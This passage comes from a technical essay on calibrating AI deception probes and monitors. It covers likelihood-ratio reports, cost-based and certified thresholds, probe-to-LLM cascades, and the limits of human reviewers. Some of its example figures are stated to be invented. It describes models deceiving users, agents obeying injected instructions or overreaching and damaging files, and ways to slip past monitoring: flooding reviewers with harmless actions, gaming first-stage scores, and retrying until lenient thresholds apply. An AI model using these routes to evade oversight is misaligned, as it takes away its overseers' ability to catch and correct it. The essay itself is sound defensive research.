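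Supporters also disagree with each other about ratios that rest on judgement alone. Gittelson and colleagues think an expert should express even a purely subjective opinion as a likelihood ratio. Morrison and colleagues cite criticism of uncalibrated, unvalidated subjective ratios. They also cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. If everyone in one group has a feature and 5% of the other group has it, the ratio is 20, but an examiner who estimated that 5% as 25% would report a ratio of 4. A probe team shouldn't invent a ratio for a hypothesis it has no data on, such as an intent to deceive.

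Supporters of the framework would start a probe report with the ratio of 30 and then explain where it came from. Lund and Iyer would center the report on the validation counts, and would accept a ratio as a supplement if the report showed how much it depended on the team's choices. The two reports would contain much of the same information. A reviewer reading hundreds of transcripts can't work out a personal ratio for each, so the company should supply a default. It should also give the counts and separate ratios for the main alternatives, so that a reviewer who knows more about a case can replace the default.

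### A report for the running example

The report below follows the list of contents. The reviewer would see it only after recording a first verdict on the transcript. Details such as version numbers and validation counts are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | On 3 December 2026, the review team asked for the probe evidence on transcript 20417. |
| Hypotheses | H₁: speaking as the assistant, the model told the user something that its own reasoning or earlier messages contradict. H₂: the model didn't do this. It answered correctly, made an honest mistake or wrote lines for a character. |
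| Score | The deception probe gave the whole transcript a raw score of 0.85. This is not a probability. |
| Strength of evidence | A score between 0.8 and 0.9 is about 30 times more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. In the calibration set, 30 of 200 deceptive transcripts and 5 of 1,000 honest ones scored in this range. Because so few honest ones did, the ratio could be as low as 13 or as high as 92. |
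| Chance of deception | We estimate that 1 ordinary transcript in 2,000 is deceptive. At that base rate, about 1 in 68 transcripts with this score is deceptive (1.5%). If you know something that justifies another base rate, use the attached table and record your reason. Don't use the share of deceptive transcripts in your queue. |
| Other alternatives | If the user asked for a story, use a ratio of about 2. If an honest mistake is the only plausible alternative, use about 9. These figures are rough, because each rests on three honest transcripts or fewer. |
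| Calibration data | English conversations of up to 8,000 tokens, from version 4.1 of the model and version 2 of the probe. In all the deceptive ones, developers had told the model to lie. The ratio may be lower for lies that nobody asked for. |
| Validation | In November, 28 of 200 new deceptive transcripts and 52 of 10,000 new honest ones scored in this range, which gives a ratio of about 27. We have not validated the separate ratios for stories and mistakes. |
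| Known failures | The probe often gives high scores to lies told by fictional characters. It also responds to some of the same phrases as the text classifier. If the classifier flagged this transcript too, use a ratio of 34 for both together. |
| Not examined | The probe did not process the two images that the user attached. The score gives no information about why the model wrote what it did. |
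| Responsible | A. Jansen, monitoring team. The validation record lists all known limitations and is available on request. |

The November test would narrow the range to about 17 to 42, because it included ten times as many honest transcripts. The company could combine the two sets to get a more precise ratio, but it would then need new transcripts for its next test.

Most of this text is the same for every transcript in the band, so software can fill it in. The screen could show the strength of evidence and the chance of deception first, with the other parts below. Warnings specific to the transcript, such as the unscored images, should stay visible.

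### The same result, overstated

Here is a bad report on the same transcript, with the fault in each statement.

| Overstated report | Fault |
|---|---|
| Our lie detector found an 85% probability of deception. | This treats the raw score as a probability. "Lie detector" also claims more than the probe can do. |
| Deception is therefore 30 times more likely than honesty. | This is the prosecutor's fallacy. In ordinary traffic, the odds are about 67 to 1 against deception. |
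| This is strong evidence. | ENFSI's scale calls a ratio of 30 moderate. The statement also has no number and no alternative hypothesis. |
| The text classifier independently agrees, which raises the ratio to 600. | The detectors respond to some of the same phrases, and their joint ratio is about 34. |
| The model knew its answer was false and tried to mislead the customer. | The company has no calibration data on belief or intent. |
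| The probe is fully validated, with a false-positive rate below 1%. | The reader can't tell how many transcripts the team tested or of what kind. A low false-positive rate also doesn't mean that few alarms are false. |
| In thousands of alarms, we have hardly ever seen a false one. | This cites experience without a count, as the FBI's hair examiners did. The company's own figures imply that nearly all alarms in this band are false. |
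| The probe has no limitations relevant to this case. | The report omits the problem with stories, the reliance on prompted lies and the two unscored images. |

Several of these statements start from a correct figure. The ratio is 30, and only 0.7% of honest transcripts score above 0.8. Someone who checked only the numbers against the calibration record could approve much of the report. Whoever reviews it before release should also check what each number is said to be a probability of.

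### Published probe results against the list

The list of contents also helps when reading what developers publish about their probes, including in system cards, the documents AI companies release with new models. These results usually describe a probe's overall performance, so they don't have to meet every requirement for a report on a single case. But a reader who wants to use them as evidence needs much of the same information.

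Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyber misuse has a detection rate of 93.1%, measured per chunk, and a 5% limit on false alarms, measured per trace. Dividing one by the other gives about 19, but the different units mean this isn't a valid likelihood ratio. If a trace had ten chunks and a single flagged chunk was enough to flag it, a 5% false-alarm rate for traces would mean a rate between 0.5% and 5% for chunks, so the ratio for a flagged chunk could be anywhere from 19 to 186. The researchers also set the 5% limit on validation data, so a report should give the false-alarm rate on test data beside it.

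The results from Kramár and colleagues meet more of the requirements. Their detection and false-alarm rates both count prompts, and they give separate false-alarm rates for coding prompts and security questions, so a reader can choose the rate that fits the case. The researchers also report the failures on very long prompts. A reviewer would still need the strength of evidence at each score, because the ratio of these rates is the same for a prompt that barely crossed the threshold and one with the highest possible score.

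## Setting thresholds for automated policies

An automated rule acts without a reviewer's judgement, so its threshold has to reflect the base rate and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let p be the chance that a transcript with a given score is deceptive. If the rule acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore better when

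p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The posterior odds are p / (1 − p), and they equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The condition becomes

likelihood ratio × prior odds > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) explains this rule for software that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) derives it for forensic evidence and notes that multiplying both costs by the same factor changes no decision. The company therefore only has to say how many needless reviews it would accept to catch one lie, without putting a price on the lie.

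Suppose 200 unnecessary reviews are acceptable for each real case caught. The prior odds in ordinary traffic are 1 to 1,999, so a review is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio is above 1,999 / 200, or about 10. Blocking a customer's task by mistake is much worse than reading a transcript unnecessarily, so blocking needs a higher threshold. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful block, the ratio must be above 1,999 / 2, or about 1,000. A score of 0.85, which has a ratio of 30, therefore justifies a review but not a block. The ratio's uncertainty range, 13 to 92, lies between the two thresholds, so it doesn't change either decision.

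The counts lead to the same threshold for reviews. Among 400,000 ordinary transcripts, reviewing every score above 0.8 catches 90 lies and takes about 2,800 needless reviews. The company considers catching 90 lies worth 18,000 reviews, so these reviews are well worth doing. Scores between 0.6 and 0.8 have a ratio of 9.8 and narrowly fail to qualify, because reviewing them too would catch 45 more lies, worth 9,000 reviews, but would take about 9,200 needless ones.

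The table adds a third action, delaying a reply until someone has read it, and shows how the required ratio depends on the base rate.

| Action | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ratio needed at 1 in 2,000 | At 1 in 200 | At 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Delay the reply | 20 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Block the task | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 |

The company caps its likelihood ratios at 150, so no score can justify blocking a transcript from ordinary traffic. But if 1 in 20 transcripts from accounts with a history of abuse is deceptive, a ratio of 30 is enough to justify blocking a transcript from that group, provided that the ratio holds for those accounts. A fixed threshold on the raw score doesn't account for how common deception is in each group, and Brümmer and colleagues see its apparent simplicity as its only advantage.

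The rule also needs calibrated ratios. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* warns that comparing uncalibrated scores with this threshold usually leads to poor decisions. For example, if the company read the raw score of 0.85 as a probability at even prior odds, it would get a ratio of 5.7 and skip a transcript it should review.

Bad calibration can make a system worse than having no system, as happened with the glass system at low base rates. Brümmer and colleagues tested a speaker verifier on very clean recordings. It separated speakers almost perfectly, with miss and false-acceptance rates of about 0.1% each at the threshold where the two were equal. But its calibration failed on these recordings, and at some base rates its decisions were worse than decisions made from the base rate alone.

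### Thresholds from a false-alarm budget

Many teams never specify how bad each kind of error would be. Instead, they decide what share of negative cases may raise an alarm, then choose the threshold that catches the most positives within that limit. Setting the threshold this way requires only negative examples, and a manager may find it easier to say how many alarms the team can handle than how bad a miss would be.

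Brümmer and colleagues object that the best threshold still depends on the costs and base rate, so a badly chosen limit does as much harm as a badly chosen cost. In the company's calibration set, a 5% limit would put the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, where the likelihood ratio is only 2.5. Acting on such weak evidence makes sense only if a miss is about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. In ordinary traffic, the limit would also allow about 20,000 false alarms for every 400,000 transcripts.

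Their other objection is that the false-alarm limit holds exactly only for the data the team used to set the threshold, and new honest transcripts might exceed that threshold more often. A team can partly address this by certifying the threshold, which means choosing it so that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit with, say, 95% confidence.

Suppose the company has m independent honest transcripts and sets its threshold at the highest of their scores. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all honest transcripts exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m transcripts score below t. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, and for 95% confidence it can be at most 5%:

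0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

The company therefore needs at least 59 honest transcripts to certify a 5% limit. Replacing 0.95 with 0.90 on the left gives 28.4, so a 10% limit needs 29. A 1% limit needs 299.

With more transcripts, the company can use a lower threshold and catch more lies. If its 1,000 honest transcripts are independent, it can certify a 1% limit at the fifth-highest honest score, which lies between 0.8 and 0.9. To be independent, each transcript has to be a separate operational unit, not one of several near-copies.

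With fewer than 59 independent units, even a threshold set at the highest score in the sample is too likely to exceed a 5% limit on false alarms. The policy should then abstain, meaning that the company takes no automatic action based on the probe and relies on other checks until it has more data. The company should report that it has no certified threshold, rather than "0% false alarms", which would be true only because the policy never raises an alarm.

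A certificate doesn't guarantee that the probe catches anything. It also covers only new transcripts that come from the same population as the calibration set.

### An audit of four benchmarks

Gao's October 2026 audit shows how certified thresholds perform in practice. It compared three monitors on each of four benchmarks: one that used activations, one that used only text and other visible information, and a combination of the two. The table shows the results for the activation monitors.

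| Benchmark | What the monitor predicts | Negative units for calibration | AUROC | Detection (false alarms), 5% limit | Detection (false alarms), 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| LASR | The model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey an instruction hidden in a tool's output | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
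| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.874 | Abstained | Abstained |

The combined monitors had slightly higher AUROCs on the first two benchmarks, at 0.957 and 0.935. They detected 64% and 72% of positives at the 5% limit, and 74% and 78% at the 10% limit. These detection rates are modest for such high AUROCs, partly because the calibration sets were small. With only 69 negatives, Gao had to set the 5% threshold for high-stakes requests at the highest negative score, and the combined monitor then raised false alarms on 0.7% of test cases. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold that detected more positives.

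Before looking at these results, Gao required 80% detection at both limits, and no monitor reached it. But the 80% was a project rule that Gao didn't derive from costs, and a monitor can be worth running with a much lower detection rate. On high-stakes requests, an alarm from the combined monitor at the 5% limit had a likelihood ratio of about 97. If the company had a monitor like that for deception, its alarms would easily justify a review.

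The AgentDojo result is more worrying. Gao set the 10% threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 negative scores, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In testing, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the result probably wasn't due to chance. The two sets used different user tasks, which may explain the difference. The company could have the same problem whenever its customers start using the model for something new.

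An overall false-alarm rate can also hide where the false alarms occur. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms on AgentDojo came from tasks that used the messaging app Slack, where its false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. A company could meet its limit while false alarms interrupted most of the work of one group of customers.

On ST-WebAgentBench, where the agent worked in customer-management software, 23 negative units were too few to set a threshold for either limit. Even a threshold at the highest of the 23 scores would have had a 31% chance of exceeding the 5% limit and a 9% chance of exceeding the 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and counted the result as an abstention, although someone might have been tempted to deploy the monitor because of its AUROC of 0.874.

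A probe with a lower AUROC can even detect more at the false-alarm limit a policy uses. When Gao trained a LASR probe to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory and came from test data Gao had already seen. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%, so training for low false-alarm rates doesn't reliably improve detection.

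The audit is too small to show how often activation monitors fail. AgentDojo had only 38 positive test cases, and the tests covered one kind of attack and one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao had also seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks before designing the analysis. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, though the results on the other 762 were similar.

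The AgentDojo figures also depend on Gao's decision to treat ten attempts at a task as one unit. At the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 5% of positives with ten attempts per unit and 36% with one. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviews or the harm from wrongful blocks, so the audit can't show whether any of these monitors would do more good than harm. It does give a strong reason to test a certified threshold on new cases before relying on it.

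### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

With a single threshold, the probe's score determines the outcome of every case, including those the probe can barely separate. A cascade uses two thresholds and sends the uncertain cases between them to a classifier that is slower and costs more to run. In the version Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, prompts that score below the lower threshold are classified as harmless, and prompts that score above the upper one are classified as attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classifies the rest.

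To choose the thresholds, the researchers start from a system in which Flash classifies every prompt. They then move prompts to the probe, beginning with those that have the lowest and highest probe scores. At each step, they move prompts from whichever end adds less error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

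On the paper's weighted error measure, the chosen probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. A cascade of the two had lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives this share as about 3%.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a first stage that uses little compute sometimes made their strongest classifier slightly more accurate. They think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. Their best first stages cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

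The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Most of the error bars in the Gemini comparison overlap. The researchers also plotted the cascades by trying different thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

The error measure matters as much as the design. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2. If only ordinary prompts and attacks count, minimising this measure means acting when the likelihood ratio is above 50 / 5, or 10, which is also the threshold in the company's rule for reviews. Each weight combines the base rate with how serious the error is, so someone with a different base rate can't simply copy the weights.

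An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which raised the equivalent threshold to 50. With that weight, the same probe design missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and falsely flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%. The attention probe, which misses most attacks hidden in very long prompts, was better than Flash with the earlier weights and clearly worse with the later ones. The researchers changed the weight because too many attacks were getting through. This was reasonable, and they disclosed it, but a company should choose its weights before it sees how they affect the ranking of classifiers.

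Cunningham and colleagues point out that attackers can also exploit a cascade by getting a harmful prompt a low score at the first stage, so that it never reaches the stronger model. The company can reduce this risk by also sending the stronger model a random sample of low-scoring transcripts. It should be more careful about randomising the thresholds. Switching at random between two pairs of thresholds can help it hit an exact budget, but an attacker could repeat a request until the more lenient pair applied.

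### How much reviewers can take on

The cost rule assumes that reviewers are as accurate on the last review of the day as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewer fatigue. A language model gave risk scores to 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying code, and every action above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

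| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan treated letting one of the worst actions through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With a reviewer who never tired, that ratio favoured sending almost every action for review. When the reviewer could tire, reviewing every action let more dangerous ones through than reviewing about two thirds of all actions.

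An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring. If the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, both policies let the attack through around 80% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of asking people to confirm each action.

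Turan's result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, as the paper acknowledges. The only reviewer was simulated, and it never recovers by taking a break. One author labeled two thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, so the best shares in the table are no guide for a company whose traffic is almost entirely honest. The paper is still useful because it considers how each extra review can make the others worse, which the cost rule ignores.

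Suppose the company's reviewers can read 1,000 transcripts carefully out of every 400,000. The cost rule would send them about 2,900. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut this to about 860, of which 60 would be deceptive. But it would miss 30 more deceptive transcripts, which the company considers as bad as 6,000 needless reviews, and would avoid only about 2,000 such reviews. The company should therefore raise the threshold for now, and hire more reviewers or add a language model as a second stage.

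### What reviewers miss

People also miss problems when they have only a few cases to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

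Participants were more careful just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers may miss more lies when they read dozens of honest transcripts between one lie and the next.

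A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked an agent's answers using either a standard record of its steps or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy as well as their speed.

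Fewer alarms don't guarantee more careful decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others set rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask or must never act. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but let through about 60% of the seven.

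Most of these participants' rules told the agent to ask, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. This shows that reviewers can make poor decisions for reasons other than overload. It doesn't contradict Turan's model, since 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone and the two groups' tasks differed in other ways.

In everyday use, some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

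A reviewer's decision to close an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the alarm was false. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly notes that repeated approval of permission prompts may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. If the company used closed alarms as honest examples in its next calibration set, lies that tired reviewers had missed would make the probe look worse than it is.

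The company can measure how many lies its reviewers miss by adding transcripts with known lies to the queue. It can then correct the cost rule, which assumes that a review always catches the lie. If reviewers catch only 40% of the lies they read, sending a deceptive transcript for review is worth an average of 80 needless reviews instead of 200. The likelihood ratio needed for a review then rises from 10 to 1,999 / 80, or about 25. A score of 0.85 would still qualify with its estimated ratio of 30, but the range around that estimate, 13 to 92, now extends below the threshold. The company would need more honest transcripts in its calibration set to be sure that these reviews were worthwhile.
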